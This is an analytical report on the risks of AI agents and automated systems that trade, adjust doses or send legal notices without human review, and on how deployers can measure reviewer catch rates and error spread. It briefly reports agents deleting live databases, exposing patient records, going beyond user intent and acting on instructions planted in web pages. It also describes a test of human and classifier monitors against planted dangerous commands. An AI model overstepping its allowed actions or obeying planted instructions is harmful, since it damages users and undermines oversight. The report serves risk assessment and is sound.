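# AI that trades, adjusts doses or sends legal notices without human review: deployment risks and how to assure against them

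## From software that advises to software that acts

Some software now acts on its decisions before anyone reviews them. A brokerage program picks a share and places the order, an insulin pump changes the dose, and a government computer sends a demand for payment. Some of these systems are decades old and follow rules simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand. Others reached ordinary customers only in 2025 and 2026 and run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who deploys or evaluates such a system needs to know what must be in place before it can work safely without a person checking each decision.

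Suppose a program follows the news about the companies in someone's portfolio. It matches a report of a fraud investigation to the wrong company and sends the owner a message advising them to sell their 200 shares. The owner sees that the investigation concerns another firm with a similar name and does nothing. If the same program had permission to sell, the same mistake would lead it to sell the shares, probably within a second or so. If the price then rose, the owner would have to pay more to buy them back, and might also owe tax on the sale.

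Letting a program act on its outputs does not change its accuracy, but its wrong outputs now have direct effects instead of only appearing on a screen. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, attributes this difference to tools, the functions a model can call to read or change things outside itself. Without tools for action, a faulty model can mislead its user but cannot change anything outside itself. Stein traces accidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed patient records to the irreversible actions that their tools allowed. A model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge the risk of deploying it.

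Authors use the vocabulary in this area loosely. In this report, an assistive tool is software whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent is software that takes actions with outside effects to pursue a goal or follow an instruction someone has given it, and a language-model agent chooses its steps with a large language model. Under per-decision review, a person approves each action before it takes effect. Under supervision, which is weaker, a person watches the system as a whole and can intervene, but does not approve each action. An unreviewed decision is an action that takes effect before any person has looked at it. For example, a trader who watches automatic orders on a screen is supervising the system, but each order is still an unreviewed decision.

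A single setting can remove human review. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, for employees who tested the US brokerage's trading agent before release, describes a setting named Trade Approvals. When it is on, the customer confirms each trade before the agent submits it. Turning it off allows the agent to trade without confirmation.

### The parts of autonomy

A deployer can separately set who starts an AI system's action, who chooses the steps, who approves, and who can undo the result. Autonomy is nonetheless commonly treated as a single quantity. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, places systems on five levels: a tool that only responds, an assistant that proposes next moves, an operator that handles a bounded workflow, a collaborator that starts work without constant prompts, and an autonomous actor that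 needs little human help. The scale gives a decent first impression of a product, but it does not distinguish between the four settings.

The owner of the share-trading program can start each sale by typing an instruction, or can leave a standing order that runs on a schedule or when the market moves. In Robinhood's test version, a scheduled task could run as often as every minute. Whichever way a sale starts, the owner can name the share and the amount, or can state an aim and let the program choose the shares.

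A person can approve each trade or approve a whole strategy in advance. With what the DRCF calls an operator, the user authorises the workflow once and the software then runs it end to end, so the individual steps are still unreviewed decisions. Approving each step does not guarantee meaningful oversight either. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. An owner who taps "confirm" on the fortieth trade of the day without reading it has reviewed that trade in form only.

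Stopping an agent usually doesn't undo what it has already done. Under Robinhood's test agreement, pausing the agent blocks new instructions, but orders the brokerage has already received stand. If the agent sold shares, the customer can buy them back at the current price.

These settings depend more on the deployment than on the product. Stein says that autonomy in general depends on how someone has configured the system and cannot be inferred from the list of tools. The same coding agent can ask before each step or carry out a long series of steps from one prompt. Two customers of the same broker, using the same model, can therefore face quite different risks.

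### Three kinds of acting system

Systems that act without review also differ in what produces the action.

The oldest kind of software that acts without human review applies fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records, and often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and so produces a debt the person does not owe. A fixed-rule system can process any number of cases at almost no cost and gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but it cannot detect when that answer is wrong.

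A control formula adds feedback. An automated insulin pump takes a glucose reading from a sensor about every five minutes, compares it with a target and adjusts delivery. In the simplest version the adjustment is proportional to the gap:

change in insulin = K × (measured glucose − target glucose)

where K reflects how strongly the wearer responds to insulin. Real pumps use more elaborate formulas, which also allow for insulin still active from earlier doses. The gain over a fixed rule is that the effect of one adjustment shows up in later readings, so the formula can correct some of its own errors. A debt letter has no next reading. But the formula handles one quantity and depends on one sensor, and if the sensor reads high, the pump will deliver too much insulin and go on doing so.

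Language-model agents can take an instruction in ordinary language and work out steps that nobody listed beforehand. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes an instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% in a day, which a fixed rule could carry out. It also includes an instruction to go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. No rule or formula can do that, because somebody would first have to write down what counts as little known, which reports matter and how to weigh them. Because an agent works out its own steps, nobody can list in advance everything it might do. It may also act on text it comes across, including instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.

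*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) likewise separates the generations of financial automation mainly by scope. Earlier systems automated a rule or a prediction, while agents carry out tasks with many steps. This wider scope does not make agents better for every task. *Evolution of Financial AI* (Asaad, 2026) argues that different types of financial AI suit different problems, and that a conventional statistical model trained on repayment records may score loan applicants better than a language model.

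| System | Who starts the action | Who or what chooses the steps | Who approves each action | What undoing involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-debt system | The agency, by running a data match | A fixed rule | Nobody | The agency withdraws the debt and refunds payments |
| Automated insulin pump | The pump, after a sensor reading | A control formula | Nobody, for routine adjustments | Nobody can take insulin back out; the wearer can eat sugar |
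| Trading agent, approvals on | The customer or a schedule | A language model | The customer | The customer declines the trade before it happens |
| Trading agent, approvals off | The customer or a schedule | A language model | Nobody | The customer makes an opposite trade at the new price |

Evidence about one kind of system tells a deployer little about the others, because people test them differently. A lawyer can read a fixed rule before any letters go out, and could have found the fault in Robodebt's income averaging that way. Researchers can run a clinical trial of an insulin pump's control formula, and because every pump of that model uses the same formula for the same narrow job, the results are some evidence of how it will work for the next wearer. Neither method works well for a language-model agent, because it has no complete rule to read and a trial covers only the tasks, instructions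 and model version tested. Years of good results with insulin pumps therefore don't justify letting a chatbot manage medication, nor does Robodebt show that language models are bad at arithmetic. Lessons about institutions probably apply more widely than error rates do, since an agency that ignores complaints about its letters will do so whatever kind of software wrote them.

### How far unreviewed action has gone by late 2026

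Stein classified about 177,000 publicly available tools for language-model agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures show that agents have acquired the means to act, mostly in software work, since 90% of the downloads were for software-related tools. They do not show how often agents act alone, because a download does not reveal whether anyone ran the tool or whether a person approved the result. The DRCF placed most practical deployments in March 2026 at its assistant and operator levels.

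Trading has gone furthest. Firms let algorithms place orders without individual approval long before language models existed, with people supervising the overall flow of orders. Private investors can now do something similar. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokerage opened its agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. The number who trade without review is certainly much smaller. Customers had opened just over 150,000 accounts for agents by then, and The Information found that some early users were mainly using them for research. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes trade approvals as on by default, although Roberts describes them as opt-in. The 2026 report from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns of agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended,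 according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Gong expects supervised and tightly constrained agents to remain the norm in finance in the near term.

In medicine, insulin pumps use control formulas to adjust doses without review every day, but language models have barely started to act without review. Utah's pilot of prescription renewals by Doctronic, a chatbot company, shows that a system can be called autonomous while clinicians still approve its decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as "autonomous AI". Months later, the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that every prescription request still required a licensed clinician's authorization. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare,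 for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Both descriptions can be true, since the AI can choose the steps while a clinician approves the result. The company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Even then, the system would not adjust doses, because the state forbids it to modify treatment plans or start new prescriptions, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

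Law firms are further behind. The clear examples of software imposing legal consequences without human review come from public bodies using fixed-rule systems such as Robodebt. Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, received its regulator's authorisation in 2025 on the understanding that the client approves each step. Artzt and deVadoss argue that in many agent workflows the decisive step already happens without human verification, but they are writing about organisations in general, not solicitors in particular.

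A buyer who sees the word "autonomous" in a brochure should ask which part of autonomy it describes. Often the software chooses the steps, but a person still has to approve the action.

### The case for removing review

There are good reasons to want to remove human sign-off. Some tasks move too fast for a person to review every decision. A pump that can adjust a dose every five minutes can do so 288 times a day, and no doctor or wearer could consider each adjustment. In markets, Stein argues, agents can carry out new trading strategies faster and more cheaply than people can, and more adaptively than older execution software.

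Software may also need to act while its user is asleep. Glucose can fall dangerously during sleep, and a pump that waited for confirmation would be useless then. Investors have a milder version of this problem, and Roberts describes a feature that lets the agent run a strategy overnight.

The argument from cost and access is strongest in medicine. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that many patients cannot easily reach or afford a physician to renew a prescription, that rural areas are short of clinicians, and that doctors are not paid for renewals they handle by email. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change from year to year. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may realistically face a choice between an unreviewed renewal and a gap in treatment, which has its own risks. Clinicians are in short supply, and Adam Oskowitz,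 who has a commercial interest as Doctronic's co-founder, told ABC News that he envisions each doctor managing thousands more patients once software takes over routine tasks.

Not all of these savings depend on removing review, though. The DRCF cites a study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 14–15% more issues per hour, and a UK government trial in which 20,000 staff reported saving 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's Copilot. In both cases, the tools assisted people who still made the decisions. A doctor also saves time by signing a renewal that software has prepared instead of starting from nothing. The case for removing the final approval therefore depends on how much of the benefit is lost by keeping it, which varies enormously. Requiring approval would eliminate the insulin pump's whole benefit, while someone who trades twice a month would spend only a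 few seconds approving each trade on their phone and would have a chance to notice that the program has the wrong company.

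## Finding out what the human reviewer was catching

A review that takes only a few seconds is worth keeping if the reviewer would notice an error such as the wrong company, and not otherwise. Some reviewers would notice, but many wouldn't, so the deployer should find out what a reviewer actually does before removing them.

Human reviewers do more than catch wrong outputs. They may know things that the system cannot see, as when a doctor renewing a prescription remembers something the patient mentioned last month. They also slow the pace, so a clerk who signs 200 letters a day can send out at most 200 wrong ones in that time. Someone who receives a letter can call the clerk to dispute it. And because the clerk's name is on the file, at least one person has a reason to care whether the letter is right.

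Regulators rely heavily on having a responsible person. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation is based on the assumption that the people it holds responsible know an activity's risks and can control them. They also see a clear risk that people who check AI suggestions will eventually rubber-stamp them instead of judging them.

A reviewer can be bad at one of these jobs and good at another. For example, a clerk who never spots a wrong figure may still be the only person who answers the phone.

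### Why people approve things that are wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, without looking for evidence against it. Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings, most of them needless, that they stop reading them. Both can lead a reviewer to click through without checking, but they need different remedies. Cutting the number of warnings may cure alert fatigue, but it doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the machine.

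Medicine has the longest record of alert fatigue, because prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies and drug interactions for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Some overrides are the right decision. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) studied 157,483 alerts over three years and found that prescribers overrode about 53% of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate, with rates ranging from 12% for alerts about patients with weak kidneys to 92% for allergy alerts. A high override rate can therefore mean careless doctors or useless alerts, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

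### Adding a person to a good machine

If people defer to machines too readily, or distrust them at the wrong moments, a person and an AI together may do worse than one of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tests with different scoring scales, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which (leaving aside a correction for small samples) is:

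g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive g means that the combination did better. Compared with people working alone, the combination had a g of 0.64, a fairly large gain. Compared with whichever of the two was better on its own, it had a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

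When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one research team show the pattern. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

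The experiments don't show that a deployer should remove the reviewer whenever the software is more accurate. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after hearing the AI's advice, so the results concern assistive tools. A reviewer who can only stop an agent has a different job. Most of the experiments also scored average performance, but a reviewer who wrongly stops ten good trades and rightly stops one ruinous trade lowers the accuracy and saves the firm. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory set-ups may not resemble real workplaces. Deployers can still use the experiments' method of measuring the person, the software and the two together, because nobody can work out the combined performance from the two separate results.

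### People approving the actions of agents

Most evidence about people who review language-model agents comes from programming, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user.

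Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching for trouble, or in this report's terms, from per-decision review to supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the less favorable reading that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The numbers fit either reading. Interruptions nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without one, and users may or may not have been watching closely during those turns.

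Users' most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply technical context it lacked or to correct it. These users were adding knowledge from outside the system, which they couldn't do if they stopped watching.

The same research covers agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the tool calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where a cautious designer would want more human involvement. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model did the classifying and had no access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere.

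These measures, including the approval rate, don't show whether people catch errors when they do look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. But if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 99%. To tell a perfect reviewer from an inattentive one, you have to show both a request they should refuse.

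Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as alert fatigue would predict. An automated classifier that assesses each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

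The study has weaknesses, and it supported a commercial decision Anthropic wanted to make, to replace manual approval with the classifier by default. The testers worked in a test environment and had no database of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, while real users often don't look at all, since 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. The 89% is also incomplete without the rate of harmless commands blocked by mistake, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

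The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. As a second check behind the classifier, the testers would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, well below the 13.6% they caught on their own. A deployer who already has an automated check should measure the reviewer on the errors that get past it.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Professionals with real money at stake can do just as badly. On a UK bank holiday in 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value. Each unit was priced at about $7,684, so the order was for $444 billion. The two UK regulators that oversee the firm, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA),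 later fined it a total of almost £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order step by step.

The trader did check the size. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

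A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which stopped individual share orders and which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click. One soft warning would normally have shown the value of the whole order, but it also relied on the missing price data, so it showed a message about the missing data instead. A last confirmation box showed the value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

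The hard blocks had by then removed $248 billion, and automatic controls further along suspended most of the rest. The system still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, during which several European indices dropped sharply. Citigroup lost $48 million. Two monitoring teams failed to raise the alarm in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about the size of the orders. The other, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

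The trader had clicked past hundreds of warnings but noticed the error on a separate risk screen, which they had opened to check a junior colleague's booking. They expected it to show a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed a short position of $800 million, which would gain if prices fell, and the position was growing.

The case is good evidence about confirmation screens, but not about the accuracy of trading software, because a person made the original mistake. The value field and the warning about total value both relied on the same dead price feed, so checking one against the other would not have helped. The risk screen worked because it used the orders that had gone through.

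### Whether better design can rescue review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies rely on people to correct the algorithm's mistakes, he argues, but the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. An agency can then justify adopting an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own by pointing to the employee who will check it. When somebody is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the algorithm.

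One could object that most review is badly designed, and that 711 warnings in an 18-line window do not test human judgement. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users refuse only 3% of requests to approve a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans come up less often, and at a point where the user probably has an opinion about them, so perhaps people should review fewer, larger decisions. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection is not necessarily a caught error. To measure how well people catch dangerous plans, someone would have to plant some and count the refusals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

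Other redesigns have worked less well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference to the results. Citigroup's last confirmation box was reasonably well designed, since it put the total in a short table of its own, but the trader clicked OK even though the total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task, fixed in advance, looks more promising. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis did this. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. Citigroup made a change of this kind within two weeks of the error, when it added a hard block that cancels any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had used a similar block since 2013. Software can reliably compare a number with a limit, and people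 are more useful for questions that need knowledge from outside the system.

Green is right about people who approve long streams of small actions. The bird photographs show that people can sometimes improve on an algorithm, but this doesn't undermine his proposal, because an agency still has to test whether its own design works before relying on it. His claim about legitimacy is harder to check, because experiments on accuracy don't measure what agencies decide to buy. Citigroup may be a similar case in a private firm. The PRA had criticised its trading controls repeatedly since 2018, yet the London desk went on relying on warnings that a trader could click away. The warnings may have made the missing limit seem less urgent, but nobody has shown that they did.

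### Measuring the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and stops. Deployers can measure it by planting errors that they already know about:

catch rate = planted errors stopped ÷ planted errors shown

1. Collect errors that the system has made or could plausibly make, and note what each would cost. Include some that a reviewer could not detect from the screen alone, such as a sale based on news about a company with a similar name.
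2. Put them into the reviewer's ordinary queue at ordinary times, including the end of a long shift. Reviewers can know that tests happen, but not when. Make sure that a planted error has no effect if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic managed this by changing only the text on the screen.
3. Count the errors that the reviewer stops, and also the correct outputs that the reviewer stops by mistake.
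4. After each catch, ask what gave the error away, and write down where that information came from.

Planted errors should be rare. A reviewer who meets one in every ten cases will probably start looking for them, and the test will then overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch. But rare errors take time to accumulate, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer stops 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Stopping 120 of 200 narrows that to roughly 53% to 67%. Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so it helps to have a second person re-examine a random sample of real decisions that the reviewer approved.

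The record of how the reviewer spotted each error shows what a replacement for the reviewer would need. If the reviewer noticed that an order was 100 times the usual size, software can make that comparison. If the reviewer recognised a customer's name and remembered a phone call, the deployer must either get such facts into the system or keep sending those cases to a person.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them are wrong. The share of wrong decisions that still get through is:

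remaining error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Wrong decisions made | Stopped by the reviewer | Still getting through | Extra errors if the reviewer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 (0.4%) | 60 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 95 (0.95%) | 5 |

Removing a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would let two and a half times as many through, while removing one who catches 5% would hardly change the number. The second system still isn't safe to run alone, because 95 of every 100 wrong decisions were already getting through while everyone believed somebody was checking them. The deployer may do better to replace the weak review with an effective check.

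Errors also differ in cost. Suppose 95 of the 100 wrong decisions are letters that overcharge someone by £20, and the other 5 each demand £20,000 that nobody owes. A reviewer who stops only those 5, because the sums look absurd, catches 5% of the errors but about 98% of the money wrongly demanded.

Even a reviewer who catches no costly errors may have been limiting how fast letters go out and handling disputes about them. For example, without the clerk, the agency can send all 10,000 letters in one night, and recipients who call will find nobody who knows their case or has the authority to withdraw the demand.

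## Calculating how far an error spreads before it is stopped

Without the clerk, the agency has to work out how many wrong letters would go out before anyone noticed. The number depends on four quantities:

wrong actions before the stop = actions per day × share wrong × share not caught × days to detection

The share not caught is one minus the catch rate. Time to detection runs from the first wrong action to the moment someone recognises the fault, and the formula assumes that the system stops at that moment. Two more quantities turn the count into harm:

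harm = wrong actions × loss per wrong action × share that nobody can undo

Suppose a clerk with a drafting tool sends 40 letters a day. One draft in 100 is wrong, the clerk catches 60% of those, and 30 days pass before anyone recognises the fault. An agent with the same error rate sends 5,000 letters a day, and nobody reviews them.

| | Letters a day | Share wrong | Share not caught | Days to detection | Wrong letters sent |
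|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with a tool | 40 | 1% | 40% | 30 | 4.8 |
| Agent without review | 5,000 | 1% | 100% | 30 | 1,500 |

The agent sends about 312 times as many wrong letters. Volume accounts for a factor of 125 (5,000 ÷ 40) and removing human review for only 2.5 (100% ÷ 40%). If the agency kept the agent but limited it to 40 letters a day, it would send 12 wrong letters in the month. If it hired 125 clerks to review all 5,000 letters a day, it would still send 600 wrong ones.

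If each wrong letter leads someone to pay £200 they don't owe, and the agency can never refund 30% of these people because they have moved or died, the agent causes £90,000 of harm and the clerk causes £288. Both figures leave out the cost of making the other refunds.

Because the quantities multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to change. Finding the fault in one day instead of 30 would cut the agent's wrong letters from 1,500 to 50. To get the same result from accuracy alone, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3,000.

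Using 30 days for both is a simplification, because sending more letters can shorten the time to detection. Suppose one wrong letter in 50 brings a complaint, and the agency investigates after the third complaint. By then it will have sent about 150 wrong letters, whether the agent or the clerk wrote them. The agent would reach that number in three days and the clerk in about two and a half years. But complaints only lead to an investigation if somebody reads them, and the clerk may have been the one reading them before the agent took over.

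The formula also treats each wrong letter as a separate event, although one error can cause others. An error can carry through the later steps of a task, recur in every case that shares its cause, change the system's own next input, or pass into other systems that rely on the output.

### Through the steps of one task

To prepare a letter, a language-model agent might find the person's file, add up their payments, look up a rule and fill in a form. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result. The chance that two steps both succeed is p × p, so for n steps:

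chance of success = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and 50 steps, this is about 0.61, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail on almost 40% of such tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find n, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s. Taking logarithms of s = pⁿ gives n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 50% reliability | Steps at 80% reliability | Steps at 99% reliability |
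|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A gain of less than one percentage point per step, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the manageable task ten times as long.

One test of this used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a list assigning numbers to common words, then had to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, it was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant success rate would have to be as low as about 95% per step to produce that, so the model's accuracy must have fallen during the run.

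To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering were not. The best of these reasoning models, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have replaced all of those tested. The researchers also say that doing well on such a task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

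When steps are not independent, pⁿ can misstate the chance of an error-free run. If an agent gets worse as its record grows, even when the record contains no errors, pⁿ based on the first step's accuracy is too high. Errors that cluster in certain tasks make it too low. Suppose half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 98% success rate per step. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the chance of finishing 50 steps without an error is 68%, not the 61% that pⁿ gives. Self-conditioning doesn't change this chance because it begins only after the first error, though it does make failed runs worse.

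### How much shorter a task must be for reliable work

Counting steps is awkward in real work, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, but a deployer usually needs a much higher success rate.

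Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted METR's results fairly well. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could therefore complete tasks of a little over three hours 80% of the time, but only tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time.

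Measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are wider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) refitted METR's data for ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. For nine of them, the fitted curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. At that ratio, the ten-hour agent would be limited to two and a half hours at most.

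Nobody really knows how long a task an AI agent can complete with 99% reliability. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk per minute falls as a task proceeds. Hamilton's curve adds a parameter, k, which is below 1 when the risk falls. For AI agents, k was near 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, that value cuts the 99% horizon from the nine minutes implied by a constant rate to about half a minute. METR's curve fits about equally well, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as Hamilton's.

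Zhao disputes that the risk falls. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve, because the agent fails the hard ones early and the longer successes come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish between the two explanations, and under Zhao's assumptions they show no sign of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, they suggest a rising risk, but that result disappears in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that people had been timed on. I would not base a deployment on either curve. It is safer to run the agent many times on tasks of the intended length and count the failures.

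These horizons also come mostly from software work, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. The commentator Naam argues in his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real work agents could do inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

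### When the agent corrects itself

The formula pⁿ assumes that an error is final, but agents often notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent corrects a share r of its errors, and each correction restores the task completely, then:

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of r. In 1,259 records of agents at work, the agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. In the 50-step example, the chance of success rises from 61% to about 80% with the desktop rate and about 71% with the web rate.

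Errors did more harm in actual tasks. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery therefore seems to help very little. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since easy ones probably produce errors that are easier to fix. Contrary to the formula, agents sometimes completed a task despite an uncorrected error.

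Better models may correct more of their errors, but this isn't guaranteed. In the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. However, the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a much more accurate model only 16.7%. The errors a strong model still makes may be the ones it is least able to recognise.

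When an agent acts without review, how quickly it recovers from errors matters more than how often. The typical recovery on desktop tasks took two steps. At that pace, an agent that puts the wrong amount in a letter and sends it on the next step will notice the mistake after the letter has gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier state after an error. This may rescue the task, but it can't retrieve a posted letter.

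### Across many cases with the same cause

An agent that fails a task will often fail it again in the same way. METR runs each task several times, and Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of these sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Running the agent again is therefore a weak check on its first answer.

A common-cause error is one fault that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Suppose the income limit for a benefit rises on 1 April, but the agent's instructions still contain the old limit. If a fifth of its 5,000 daily letters depend on that limit, it will send 1,000 wrong letters a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. A single clerk who missed the change would send 8 a day. Some of the other 124 clerks would probably have heard about the change, and one of them might tell the clerk.

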